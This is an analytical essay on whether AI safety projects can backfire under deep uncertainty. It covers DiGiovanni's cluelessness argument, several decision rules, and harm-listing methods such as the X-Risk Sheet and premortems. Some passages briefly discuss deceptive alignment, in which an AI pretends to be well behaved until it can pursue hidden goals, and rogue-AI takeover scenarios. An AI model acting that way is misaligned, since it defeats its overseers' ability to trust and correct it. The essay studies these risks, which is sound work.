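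People who want to improve the long-run future typically pick a terrible outcome, study its causes, and work on whatever seems most likely to prevent it. DiGiovanni thinks this approach is reliable only if two conditions hold.

He calls the first "outcome robustness", meaning that the outcome the project aims for must be better overall than what would otherwise happen. If a project tries to stop AI from seizing control, the futures in which it succeeds must be better than the ones it prevents, after taking into account everything that follows.

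The second condition is implementation robustness, which requires the project to move the outcome in the intended direction without large side effects on anything else that matters. A project against AI takeover could fail this condition by making a takeover more likely, for instance by speeding up AI development, or by making a takeover less likely but a war more likely. DiGiovanni allows that a project with side effects can still be good, as long as there is reason to think that the side effects are good on balance or smaller than the main benefit (an offset ratio below 1).

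Most of the backfire paths that people discuss in AI safety threaten only the second condition. A project could satisfy the second condition and still fail the first. Its defenders may check carefully for side effects without asking how good the future will be if the project succeeds.

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem by modelling how an AI safety project changes the probabilities of four kinds of long-run future. In three of them, rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans permanently decide what happens as civilisation spreads through space. The fourth covers everything else, such as nobody from Earth ever colonising space. To get the project's total effect, he multiplies each change in probability by the value of that future and adds the results. The table shows one pair of cases. All the numbers are DiGiovanni's own guesses, which he describes as wild.

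| Future | Change in probability | Value, case 1 | Effect, case 1 | Value, case 2 | Effect, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

In both cases, the project cuts the probability of a rogue AI future by two percentage points and shifts half of that probability to a future run by benevolent humans. The total effect is positive if that future is worth 2.0 and negative if it is worth 0.2. With the other numbers fixed, the break-even value is 1.42.

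A value of 0.2 makes benevolent humans worse than rogue AI. DiGiovanni goes this low because humans might be unusually stubborn about moral questions and settle their values permanently after too little thought, while AI might reflect more or cooperate better. But the project does harm even if benevolent humans are worth 1.4, twice as much as rogue AI, because nearly half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to "other" futures, which are worth nothing in this example.

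So the reversal depends on giving a rogue AI future a fairly high value. If that value is 0, the project is good in both cases, with totals of +0.0198 and +0.0018. DiGiovanni lets the value range from 0 to 1, but many people who work on AI safety would put it at or near 0 and reject the second case.

The reversal also matters only to people who want to improve the whole future. The survival odds rise in both cases, because a rogue AI future is one in which humanity has permanently lost control. The nonprofit's claim is about survival odds, so it has to satisfy only the second condition, but DiGiovanni thinks that may fail too. He estimates that the project could do anything from lowering the probability of a rogue AI future by two percentage points to raising it by one, partly because the work could speed up AI or make companies complacent.

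### How people come across considerations

DiGiovanni argues that the considerations people have thought of are a biased sample of all there are, and that nobody knows the direction of the bias. This makes them a less reliable guide to the rest than a fair sample would be. People notice possibilities that interest them and pick up others from friends and from what they read. A small community can keep repeating its founders' concerns for years.

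Suppose a team has thought of ten equally important considerations about its project, and seven are favourable. If the ten are a fair sample, about 70% of all the considerations are favourable. But if the team notices favourable ones three times as easily as unfavourable ones, the true share is about 44%. If it notices unfavourable ones twice as easily, perhaps because people who worry more go into AI safety, the share is about 82%. These numbers are invented, but a team that can't rule out either bias can't tell whether most of the considerations favour its project.

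The most natural reply is that if you have no idea which way unknown considerations point, you should treat them as cancelling out on average, as Greaves does with the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that people learn something about the unknown considerations whenever they discover a new one. Suppose you support a campaign for the welfare of AI systems, and then realise that public sympathy for AI might help a misaligned system take over. That gives you some reason to suspect that the campaign has other drawbacks you haven't noticed, but it's unclear how strong that reason is.

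A commenter on his post thought this answer refuted the argument, because if new considerations show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions, and that not knowing how to update is different from having nothing to update on.

Another reader objected that the AI welfare example is unlikely because it requires a misaligned AI, a situation in which public sympathy is useful to it, and a campaign that makes a real difference to how much sympathy it gets. The reader added that if people have tried hard to find a more plausible way for the campaign to backfire and failed, that is some evidence that there isn't one. This is a good reason not to give every imaginable harm equal weight. But the intended benefits of safety work often depend on long chains of events too, and some harms, such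 as an earlier release, require only short ones.

### Whether the uncertainty is that severe

Greaves herself doesn't accept DiGiovanni's empirical premise about AI. In a 2021 paper, she and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, considered whether imprecise probabilities would undermine the case for working on the far future. They thought not, because they didn't believe that any reasonable set of probability assignments includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. A set that included a negative figure would be even less reasonable.

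DiGiovanni thinks this badly underestimates how such work could backfire. He argues, as above, that nobody knows what the unknown possibilities contain and that even the known ones are too coarse to value. Neither side can prove its case, as Mogensen conceded about his own. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is more plausible for AI safety work as a whole than for a single project, since a large and varied field is less likely to do net harm than any one of its parts. But someone who takes seriously the chance that safety concerns helped start the race between AI companies will struggle to rule out a negative value even for the whole field.

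Some critics argue that some actions are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni agrees that it would be obviously wrong to kill your family and friends, but says this is because of moral rules that don't depend on total consequences. He thinks nobody can simply see that one action has better consequences for the entire future, because that judgement is only as good as the weighing behind it, and the weighing is too complicated to trust to intuition. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already distrust their intuitions about total consequences.

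### Forecasting records

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, thinks people's guesses about which actions tend to do good should be slightly better than chance. His evidence is that good forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about world politics, even though next year's situation is always new in some ways and they can't list everything that might happen. He argues that judging which actions tend to do good is a similar mental process. Guesses that are slightly better than chance are enough for a best guess about the direction, as long as the good and bad effects are equally large.

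DiGiovanni accepts that the forecasting record is weak evidence in favour of guesses about total consequences. But nobody has checked such a guess against the result, and he thinks these guesses may systematically reflect something else, such as which considerations people happen to have come across. If the chance that a guess is right could be anything from 0.47 to 0.56, the evidence doesn't establish that the guess is better than a coin flip.

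This part of the dispute probably matters most for AI safety projects, because their consequences range from the near term to the far future. Lewis's argument is fairly strong for questions on which forecasters can be scored, such as whether a company releases a model this year or whether a law passes, both of which affect the survival odds. It is much weaker for whether a future run by humans would be better than one run by AI, because forecasters can't be scored on that.

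### The challenge to name a clear reversal

DiGiovanni also argues from history that people who try to improve the world have often discovered considerations that reversed their view of what to do, so they should expect to discover more. *What’s the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you’re aware of?* asks for a case in which people had a confident estimate in one direction, learned of a new consideration, and then had a confident estimate in the other. The story about Hitler doesn't count, because it is a case of simple cluelessness.

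DiGiovanni had suggested the example of early warnings about advanced AI, which presumably seemed clearly good at the time but may have encouraged people to build it. The questioner doubted this example, guessing that most of those involved had always thought they might do harm. Another suggested example was gunpowder, which Chinese alchemists are said to have found while looking for an elixir of life. They could hardly have imagined modern war, but they probably had no confident estimate of gunpowder's effects on the world, and people still aren't sure what its total effect has been.

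DiGiovanni also cites Greaves and MacAskill's example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. Such people would plausibly have missed the considerations that mattered most to their decisions, such as the benefits of science. The example shows how much they didn't know, but it doesn't show that what they would have done instead was harmful.

In a smaller case, one of DiGiovanni's critics had told him that donations to a charity for farmed shrimp were robustly beneficial in expectation. About six months later, the critic no longer knew whether the charity's main work did good or harm, because it might affect the enormous number of tiny animals living in soil. The critic went from confidence to doubt about the direction of the effect, but did not reverse their view.

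The challenge can't be met if nobody can know the total consequences of an action, because nobody could then confirm that they had reversed. But this also weakens DiGiovanni's appeal to history, since he can show only that people's opinions about total effects have often changed direction, not that the effects themselves have. The clearest reversals come from areas where someone measured the result, such as the prison visits that were supposed to keep teenagers out of crime, and those reversals concern one effect over a few years.

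### Knowing enough and knowing too little

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety, objects that people face the same difficulties in simple decisions as in large ones: their models are crude, and there are possibilities they haven't considered. Nobody can list every consequence of making a sandwich, for example. If those difficulties don't leave people clueless about whether to make one, it isn't clear why they should leave people clueless about the future.

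DiGiovanni answers that it is a matter of degree. You know too little when your comparison depends on arbitrary assumptions about the details you can't see. A sandwich will feed you at lunch whatever you assume about those details, but equally defensible assumptions about the total consequences of an AI safety project give opposite answers, as in his table.

That test is principled, but it doesn't establish where the line falls. One critic tried to find the line by imagining a series of choices. If pressing a button is certain to cause human extinction, and extinction is bad, you clearly shouldn't press it. You should also stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone, although a failed attempt might make the survivors more careful. That possibility matters more if the attackers are a group of biologists, who are less likely to succeed. Lobbying the American government to take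 nuclear extinction more seriously could do harm in several ways, such as by alarming Russia or distracting attention from AI. The critic suspected that the line comes before any choice people really face, but couldn't say where.

A vague line can still separate clear cases, just as some people are tall and others short even though tallness has no exact cutoff. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every real-world choice, so a single realistic exception would refute it. The best candidates are projects with a narrow aim and few side effects. A security patch that stops thieves from copying one company's most dangerous model is a better candidate than the toolkit, which any company can use for any purpose.

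## How to choose when the direction is undetermined

The nonprofit has to either release its toolkit or withhold it, even if nobody can work out which is better overall. Suppose the earlier table is right that releasing the toolkit lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 points if it has a modest effect on release dates and raises it by 0.2 points if the effect is large. Suppose also that the nonprofit can only narrow the chance of a large effect to between 30% and 70%. The expected result of releasing the toolkit then ranges from a 0.05-point increase in risk to a 0.15-point reduction. Maximality rules out an option only if another is better under every reasonable probability, so it allows the nonprofit to do either.

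Other rules would help it more, and several of them appeared in a 2026 essay competition on the EA Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) invited replies to DiGiovanni's unawareness argument and offered $7,000 in prizes, plus up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. Aldred and Tremlett (2026, *Results*) counted 76 entries. Elliott Thornley came first, and Magnus Vinding shared second place with a writer who goes by Impartial Partially.

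The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and the researcher Jesse Clifton. They saw some promise in the winning essays but did not change their minds significantly, and they did not award the $50,000. All three had already published work that takes cluelessness seriously, so they knew the arguments well but were hardly neutral. Vinding had dealt with each of them before and entered under a pseudonym to make the judging fairer.

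### Going with a best guess

The simplest rule is to settle on one probability for each uncertainty that matters and choose the option with the highest expected value. If the nonprofit's best guess is a 50% chance of a large effect, the toolkit lowers the risk by 0.05 points on average, so the nonprofit should release it. If its best guess is above 60%, it should withhold the toolkit.

Michael Dickens, whose essay made the judges' shortlist, defends this rule. He thinks people should act as if they had exact probabilities, even if they never write them down. People can often make good judgments before anyone can explain how. Mathematicians can sense that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it, and people learned from evidence before Bayes' theorem was published in 1763. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism, such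 as doubt that the outside world exists. Someone who gave up every belief she couldn't prove to a sceptic would have hardly any left.

DiGiovanni objects that the guess is arbitrary. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he argues that the case for always having such definite beliefs is weak and that there is a workable alternative. A director who guesses 55% will release the toolkit and one who guesses 65% will not, and perhaps neither can explain why her number is better. DiGiovanni calls a verdict arbitrary if, on balance, it has no more justification than another, though the justification need not be a formal proof. The example of the mathematicians doesn't fully answer this objection, because other people can eventually check many of their hunches, which gives them a track record.

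The two also disagree about weak evidence. Suppose you can't tell whether pausing AI would make people safer, having considered, among other things, an open letter for a pause with nearly 34,000 signatures. Later it has 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks such a small addition shouldn't settle the question if you had no idea before. Dickens replies that he would have learned something if the number had grown faster than he expected, but that a little more thought about the arguments would probably change his mind more than the 6,000 extra signatures would. He seems right about the signatures, but his reply also means that his verdict in a close case depends on when he stops thinking.

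### Simulated agents

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, reported an attempt to measure what each attitude costs. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, programmed the simulations and wrote the entire essay. dan.pandori chose the line of argument, read the code and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn it picks one of ten projects, about half of which are harmful, or a safe option worth zero. After picking a project, it gets a rough measurement of the project's value. There were three main agents:

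- The best-guesser starts with a single set of probabilities and updates it.
- The cautious agent has a range of estimates for each project, and picks a project only if even its lowest estimate is above zero.
- The permissive agent has the same ranges, but picks at random from all the options that maximality allows.

Across 300 runs, the best-guesser averaged about 661 points and the permissive agent about 670, a difference small enough to be chance. Having vague beliefs therefore did almost no harm in this setting. The permissive agent began with all eleven options open and had narrowed them to fewer than two on average by turn 100. The cautious agent scored zero because it refused to act on its vague beliefs. It never tried a project, so it never learned anything that would have narrowed its ranges.

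The second simulation removed the feedback. An agent chose once between two actions with equal and opposite values, and never saw the result. Over 200,000 trials, going with a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. This was almost inevitable, since the simulation made the agent's guess independent of the truth. The simulation therefore can't show whether people's real guesses about AI safety are better than chance.

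In the third, an agent can stay in a familiar area worth 1 point a turn or explore a new one. The new area turns out to be worth 2 points a turn, or else costs the agent 50 points once and sends it home. With T turns available, exploring is better if the chance of a good result is above

51 / (T + 51).

That threshold is 84% with 10 turns but only 9% with 500. An agent that can only narrow the chance to between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 turns, even under maximality.

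DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows how many turns humanity has. He added that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse a verdict. A mistake with AI might also end the game. If a bad result left the agent with nothing, the break-even chance would be 50% however many turns it had. The nonprofit can learn from experience whether companies that use its toolkit release their systems sooner, but it can't learn about extinction this way.

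### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Another approach is to base the decision on the consequences one can judge and set aside, or bracket, the rest. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into exact rules and applied them to Mogensen's choice between bednets and Make-A-Wish. In their simplified version, bednets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for the nets.

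The total expected value of the wish is 6, and that of the nets ranges from −60 to 15, so maximality doesn't favor either. This problem arises only because the totals include future generations. If the donor sets them aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

The rule has two versions. Under bottom-up bracketing, you drop each individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. Under top-down bracketing, you look for the largest groups whose combined welfare you can compare across the options, and if the same option is better for each group, you choose it. Both versions favour the nets, but in other cases they can favour different options. In the next example, nobody has any idea how likely some claim X is to be true.

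| Option | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

It is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cara. Bottom-up bracketing drops them both and favours A because it gives Ann one point, although B is certain to produce 20 points in total and A only 11. Top-down bracketing keeps all three people and favours B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

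*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends choosing A. Ann has a clear complaint if you choose B, but neither Ben nor Cara has one if you choose A. If reasons to help come from individual people, you should ask what each person would want before adding anything up. DiGiovanni said that the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version. Mogensen was less sure, because the result depends on how you pick out the individuals. For example, if "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 points under B, A is certain to be worse for Twiggy.

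Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people in which P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. The circle arises because the second person is left out of the first two comparisons but counts in the third. This seems to make a bracketer easy to exploit. Suppose she owns P and someone offers to swap it for a slightly worse version of P, with chances to trade for Q and then R if she refuses. She foresees that refusing will lead her to take Q, which she ranks below even the worse P. So she accepts the swap, although she could have kept P.

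They propose comparing whole plans. The decision-maker first rules out any plan that she would have a clear reason, based on total value, to abandon partway through, then applies bracketing to the plans that remain. This avoids the trap, but they aren't confident it is the best solution and suspect it may go wrong when people can gather information before choosing. That is a serious gap for AI safety, where people expect to learn a lot between decisions.

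Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes, since people usually know less about effects in the far future. One reader objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive bednets, so AI risk is also a near-term problem. DiGiovanni replied that he doubted any particular project lowers that risk in expectation. He also expected the best animal welfare work to do more good in the near term.

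Bracketing could still favour releasing the toolkit because people who use chatbots this year would get fewer dangerous answers, a benefit that has little to do with extinction. But the same people might die in an AI catastrophe. If you treat each user as one beneficiary, you have to set her aside, because the toolkit might make her life as a whole better or worse. If you treat each short period of her life as a separate beneficiary, you can count this year and set aside the uncertain later years. Kollin and colleagues suggest using short periods of life or regions of space and time. Clifton thinks regions are much more likely to yield usable verdicts but don't seem morally important in themselves. Bracketing is hard to rely on here because its verdict on the toolkit depends on this choice.

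### Preferring by degrees

Vinding's essay, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, keeps the range of expected values but rejects the all-or-nothing verdict. He thinks the case for one option over another can be stronger or weaker even when neither wins under every probability. One simple measure compares a project with doing nothing. If the project's range includes both positive and negative values, its score is

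midpoint of the range / half the width of the range.

The toolkit's range of −0.05 to +0.15 has a midpoint of 0.05 and a half-width of 0.10, so its score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the project is better than nothing under every assignment, and −1 means it is worse under every assignment. The nonprofit therefore has a moderately good case for release.

Greater uncertainty weakens a case gradually under this measure. A project with a guaranteed benefit of 1 scores 0.25 if its other effects could be anywhere from −4 to +4, and 0.01 if they could be anywhere from −100 to +100. To compare two projects, Vinding suggests dividing the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths, unless one is better under every assignment. A project that ranges from −1 to 100 then beats one that ranges from −100 to 1 by a score of about 0.98, though even in this case maximality may not rank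 either project above the other.

The judges doubted that anyone knows the limits of the ranges well enough. If it were also reasonable to put the chance of a large effect on release dates at 90%, the toolkit's range would be −0.15 to +0.15 and its score would fall to zero. If 100% were reasonable, the score would be about −0.14. Vinding accepts that vague limits produce vague scores, but he expects far fewer unclear cases than under maximality. That is plausible when the limits are only slightly vague, but for most AI safety projects, people disagree about the limits almost as much as about the answer.

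Clifton raised the more technical problem that events affecting both options equally can reverse their order. In Vinding's own example, A ranges from −1 to 1 and B from −2 to 0, so A ranks higher. Adding the same background event to both options shifts A's range to −2 to 0 and B's to −1 to 1, so B ranks higher. This happens because the event is bad under the assignment where A does best and good under the one where B does worst. A donor's choice between two safety projects could therefore depend on her uncertainty about an election that neither project affects. Vinding isn't convinced that this is a fault, since the donor is comparing total outcomes and the election is part of them.

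Vinding recommends research that improves people's estimates, and building up money and skilled people that can serve many purposes later. DiGiovanni thinks these also have large side effects that nobody can weigh. The money and skills can serve purposes that funders don't welcome, as Epoch AI's donors found when some of its staff left to start Mechanize.

### Ruling out options that are never best

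The argument in Thornley's winning essay depends on adding a third option. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so that any probability from below 1% to above 99% seems reasonable. You can save 100 people if the claim is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Maximality doesn't rule out saving the one, because either of the first two options might have less than a 1% chance of succeeding. But whatever the probability, at least one of those two saves 50 or more people in expectation. Saving one person is therefore never the best option, and Thornley thinks choosing it would be wrong.

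Thornley then adds a coin toss to the example. If you toss a coin to decide which bet to take, you save 50 people in expectation, whatever the probability of the claim. This beats saving one person under every probability assignment, so even maximality favours it. More generally, under fairly mild conditions, if an option is best under no assignment, some lottery over the other options beats it under all of them. No lottery can do so if the option is the single best under at least one assignment. Thornley's rule is to avoid options that are best under no assignment and allow those that are the single best under at least one. He concludes that people are justified in preferring some actions to others even if all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

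Suppose the nonprofit considers giving the toolkit to a random half of the companies that want it. If the toolkit's effects are proportional to the number of users, and running the selection costs a little, this compromise is never the best option. Full release is better if the toolkit does good, and no release is better if it does harm. Tossing a coin to choose between those two has the same expected effect as the compromise, without the cost. The rule therefore eliminates the compromise, but it doesn't settle whether to release the toolkit, because full release and no release are each best for part of the range from 30% to 70%.

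Clifton thought this was a neat argument, but called being best under some assignment "a very thin form of support". Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the single best choice under one assignment and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He didn't want such weak support to override other plausible moral views. He also disliked preferring the coin toss to an option when you may no longer prefer the result to that option once the coin has landed.

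It is also hard to tell which options are never best. Thornley's test compares an option with its neighbours. He argues that a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is never best, because no amount of reflection would make it seem better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that an option can fail to beat both neighbours without losing to either. To find an option that is sometimes best, Thornley suggests using the probabilities you would give if someone forced you to name numbers. He admits that this brings clueless people almost back to maximising expected value with one set of probabilities. The method is therefore still open to the objection that the numbers are arbitrary.

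### The standing of doing nothing

None of these rules supports inaction as a general policy when someone can't tell whether a project helps, even if inaction feels safer. If releasing the toolkit is neither better nor worse than keeping it back, the comparison favours neither option. A best-guesser gives inaction an expected value like any other option. Vinding's first measure sets inaction at zero, so any project with a clearly positive score has a better case. Thornley allows inaction only if it passes the same test as other options. The cautious agent in *The Learning Trap* failed because it followed an extra rule that favoured the safe option, and DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended such a rule.

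Withholding the toolkit also has unknown effects. The companies may write their own, worse software, and the nonprofit's engineers will work on something else, perhaps at an AI company.

Waiting has one advantage, which is that the nonprofit can still release the toolkit next year but can't take it back once others have copied it. This matters if the nonprofit expects to learn something important in the meantime and the delay does little damage. But it may learn very little without trying the toolkit on real companies. A small trial could be worth more than either waiting or full release. Thornley's objection to half-measures wouldn't apply to such a trial, because of what the nonprofit would learn from it.

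### Reasons that don't depend on total consequences

DiGiovanni's argument doesn't rule out moral reasons other than total consequences. He imagines someone deciding whether to kick a puppy. Kicking it might outrage an onlooker who works on AI safety, make him work harder and so help to prevent extinction, or it might have the opposite effect. Considering total consequences alone might not tell her what to do, but she can still refuse because kicking puppies is cruel.

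It is less obvious how to combine such reasons with a view that doesn't settle what to do. If she gives 90% of the weight to total consequences and 10% to other moral views, and then averages, the huge uncertainty about total consequences can leave the average undetermined, whatever the other views favor. DiGiovanni proposes applying bracketing to the moral views themselves, so the decision-maker sets aside those that leave her clueless and follows the rest.

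For the toolkit, these reasons may conflict. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If they are right, the nonprofit would have some reason to hold back. A promise to its partner companies would be a reason to go ahead. Whatever the nonprofit decides, it shouldn't tell its donors that the toolkit can only help, because that would be dishonest.

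## Methods for listing the ways a project could do harm

The nonprofit could tell its donors how the toolkit might do harm and how it plans to respond, but it would first need a list of possible harms. Machine-learning researchers, career advisers, psychologists, public health researchers and engineers have all developed methods for making such a list, and each method tends to turn up different harms.

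### A questionnaire for research papers

The X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) is a form with 15 questions that researchers answer about their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) designed it in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, partly because they thought naive attempts to make AI safer could backfire. Seven questions need a written answer, and the other eight are boxes to tick.

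The first eight questions are about the intended benefit. Researchers describe which dangers the work reduces and imagine a future in which it prevents a sudden, large loss of life. They tick boxes for signs that the benefit may never arrive, such as a method that reduces performance so much that companies won't adopt it unless the law requires it.

The next six are about side effects on capabilities. The researcher has to:

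1. explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities;
2. name a way in which it speeds up capabilities or brings existential risks closer;
3. tick a box if it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on;
4. tick a box if it helps with any of a long list of general goals, which includes reasoning, planning, efficiency and "executing clear instructions";
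5. tick a box if general intelligence or education strongly predicts how good people are at the skill in question;
6. tick a box if the gain in safety comes with, or results from, a gain in other capabilities.

The last question leaves room for anything else.

The toolkit gets a tick for "executing clear instructions", since following written rules is more or less the same thing. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer is enough to decide whether a piece of work reduces existential risk, so the tick alone is not a reason to reject the toolkit. They recommend measuring both the gain in safety and the effect on ordinary capability tests, and the tick gives the nonprofit a good reason to make the second measurement.

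Asking people to name a way of doing harm can reveal harms that the boxes don't cover. One of the worked examples is about Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, its makers had made a popular software library generate text more efficiently, which also helps people who work on capabilities. They thought the effect was small because other tools already gave similar speedups. They were probably right, but thinking about moral behaviour in games would not have led anyone to this possible harm.

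In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) filled in the sheet for a method of reading and changing a language model's internal activity. They give the model examples that bring out honesty or dishonesty, record its activity, and look for a pattern that goes with honesty. They can then watch for that pattern, or strengthen it to make the model more honest. On capabilities, they answered that the method doesn't broadly improve them because it only makes small adjustments to an already trained model.

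The team instead named the harm that people may worry less about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to be well behaved until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. Companies or countries may then race harder. This is risk compensation, and the team could contribute to it by writing, in another answer on the same sheet, that they now had "traction on deceptive alignment", historically the least tractable of the specific ways AI might go rogue.

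Zou and colleagues deserve credit for naming a harm unrelated to capabilities. But researchers can complete the form by naming just one harm, without estimating its size or saying what they will do about it. The answer leaves out misuse, for example, although someone who can use this method to make a model more honest can presumably also use it to make the model less honest.

### Lists of harms that other people have noticed

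The quickest method is to take an existing list of harms and check whether each one applies to the project. A forum post from 2026 lists ways AI safety work might do net harm, limited to those its author takes seriously. Most have come up already, including faster progress in capabilities, a false sense of security, polarising campaigns, concentrated power and harm to the AI systems themselves, but two are new. The first is that trying to control AI systems could make them hostile, especially if they behave like the humans they learned from and come to see people as oppressors. The second is that a field that grows quickly and becomes more professional might lose some of its honesty and clear thinking.

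The author also listed the harms they had left out and why, which few people bother to do:

- Safety measures might hold back careful companies and let reckless ones pull ahead. The author felt that Anthropic's rise to the lead had somewhat undermined this.
- Writing about dangerous AI might teach models to be dangerous. The author doubted that this matters much, because models read so much else and go through so much training afterwards.
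- False alarms might cost the field its credibility. Few safety researchers now predict doom with much confidence, so the author expected little damage.
- The future might not be worth saving. But AI would probably spread through space whether or not humans survived, so the author didn't count this as an argument against safety work in particular.

The second of these reasons is the most doubtful, since Tice and colleagues found that later training weakened the effect in small models but didn't reliably remove it. Still, other people can check reasons that are written down. If Anthropic fell behind next year, for example, anyone using the list would know which item to put back.

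A reader of the post added that software that makes AI safer could also give attackers a way in. Security software usually has extensive access to the system it protects, and attackers have a long history of breaking in through it. This risk applies directly to the toolkit, which many companies would install in the middle of their chatbots.

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* is more about how people run projects than about what the projects do. It describes six kinds of accident:

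- making mistakes that a more experienced person would have avoided;
- damaging the reputation of a whole field;
- taking money, staff or attention from something better;
- locking a field into a poor choice;
- discouraging others from working on the same problem;
- making it harder for people in the field to coordinate.

A first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian makes things worse if a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance decides not to as a result. The nonprofit could do similar harm by announcing a free toolkit and deterring a stronger team that was about to start on one. The harm would be greater if the nonprofit never finished its toolkit. 80,000 Hours counts announcing a project and then abandoning it among the most avoidable forms of this harm.

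The charity includes its own mistakes. Early on, it got easy publicity by advising people to earn a lot and give it away, and many people still think this is its main advice. Similarly, Dalton and Vollmer said in a talk about accidental harm that the first person to speak publicly about safe AI development may shape how everyone else talks about it, and does damage if someone better would soon have spoken instead.

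This kind of list is most useful in what 80,000 Hours calls fragile fields. A field is fragile if it is new, gets little feedback on whether it is succeeding, lacks expert consensus, or has opponents who can exploit its mistakes. The charity considers global health relatively safe and thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends.

It also warns about the unilateralist's curse, a problem Bostrom named. Suppose ten groups could each release the same harmful toolkit, and each has a 15% chance of wrongly judging it to be beneficial. If they judge independently and act alone, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them releases it. The remedy is to ask other informed people first and hold back if a significant minority expects serious harm. People who only think the project is useless don't count towards that minority, because people are unenthusiastic about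 most projects.

### Imagining that the harm has already happened

Sometimes a member of the team already knows what is wrong and doesn't like to mention it. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described a short exercise for getting such people to speak:

1. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone writes down all the reasons they can think of, working alone and including those that would normally seem impolitic.
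3. Each person in turn reads out one new reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
4. The project manager then goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team preparing software for military planners imagined that the project had failed and listed possible reasons. A member who had been silent throughout a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The people who wrote it had already found a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Asking for reasons for an imagined failure makes criticism part of the task, so people can raise problems without seeming disloyal.

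When the exercise is used for a safety project, the leader needs to tell the team that the project did harm, not just that it failed. A toolkit that nobody installs has failed spectacularly but done hardly any harm, and a team told only that it failed will mostly talk about money and marketing. The leader could instead announce that five years have passed, hundreds of companies use the toolkit, it works exactly as promised, and an AI catastrophe is now more likely because of it. The team then lists only ways the toolkit could have caused harm.

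One person can do something similar by setting a quota of harms to name. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity asked a reader who wanted to help to imagine organising a conference on AI safety, and to name five or six ways it could do net harm. The reader came up with seven. For example, a speaker might bring up eugenics and cause a scandal. A charismatic speaker might win money for a project that later sped up dangerous AI. A bus crash on the way might kill several important researchers. Or the conference might attract only people who were already convinced, leaving the organisers to think that leading AI researchers agreed with them and needed no further persuasion.

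That last answer is the best, because it could follow from an event that everyone enjoyed and thought a success. The bus crash is mostly padding, since it could happen on the way to any conference. A quota produces some padding, but it also makes people continue after the one or two answers that come easily. The commenter took the reader's answers as a sign that the reader was more likely to do good. They were promising, though noticing a harm is easier than avoiding it.

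### Drawing the programme's dark side

Public health planners often draw a logic model, a diagram of what goes into a programme, what happens in it and how this leads to the intended result. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) proposed drawing a second diagram to show how the same programme could do harm. It should cover both "paradoxical effects", where a programme worsens the problem it was trying to reduce, and harm to other outcomes. For a project on AI takeover, a higher risk of takeover would be a paradoxical effect, and a higher risk of dictatorship would be harm to another outcome.

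Bonell had learned the need for this when he led the evaluation of a programme in England that offered extra education, sports, arts and mentoring to teenagers aged 13 to 15, partly to prevent pregnancies. The evaluators compared 27 places with the programme to 27 similar places without it. Even after adjusting for other differences, they found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the programme, and more than twice as many young people playing truant. The groups weren't random and many participants dropped out of the study, so the evaluators concluded only that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful. They hadn't considered beforehand how it might do harm, so they hadn't collected the data to explain the result.

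Bonell and colleagues suggest three ways to draw the dark diagram, and show what each might have revealed in this case.

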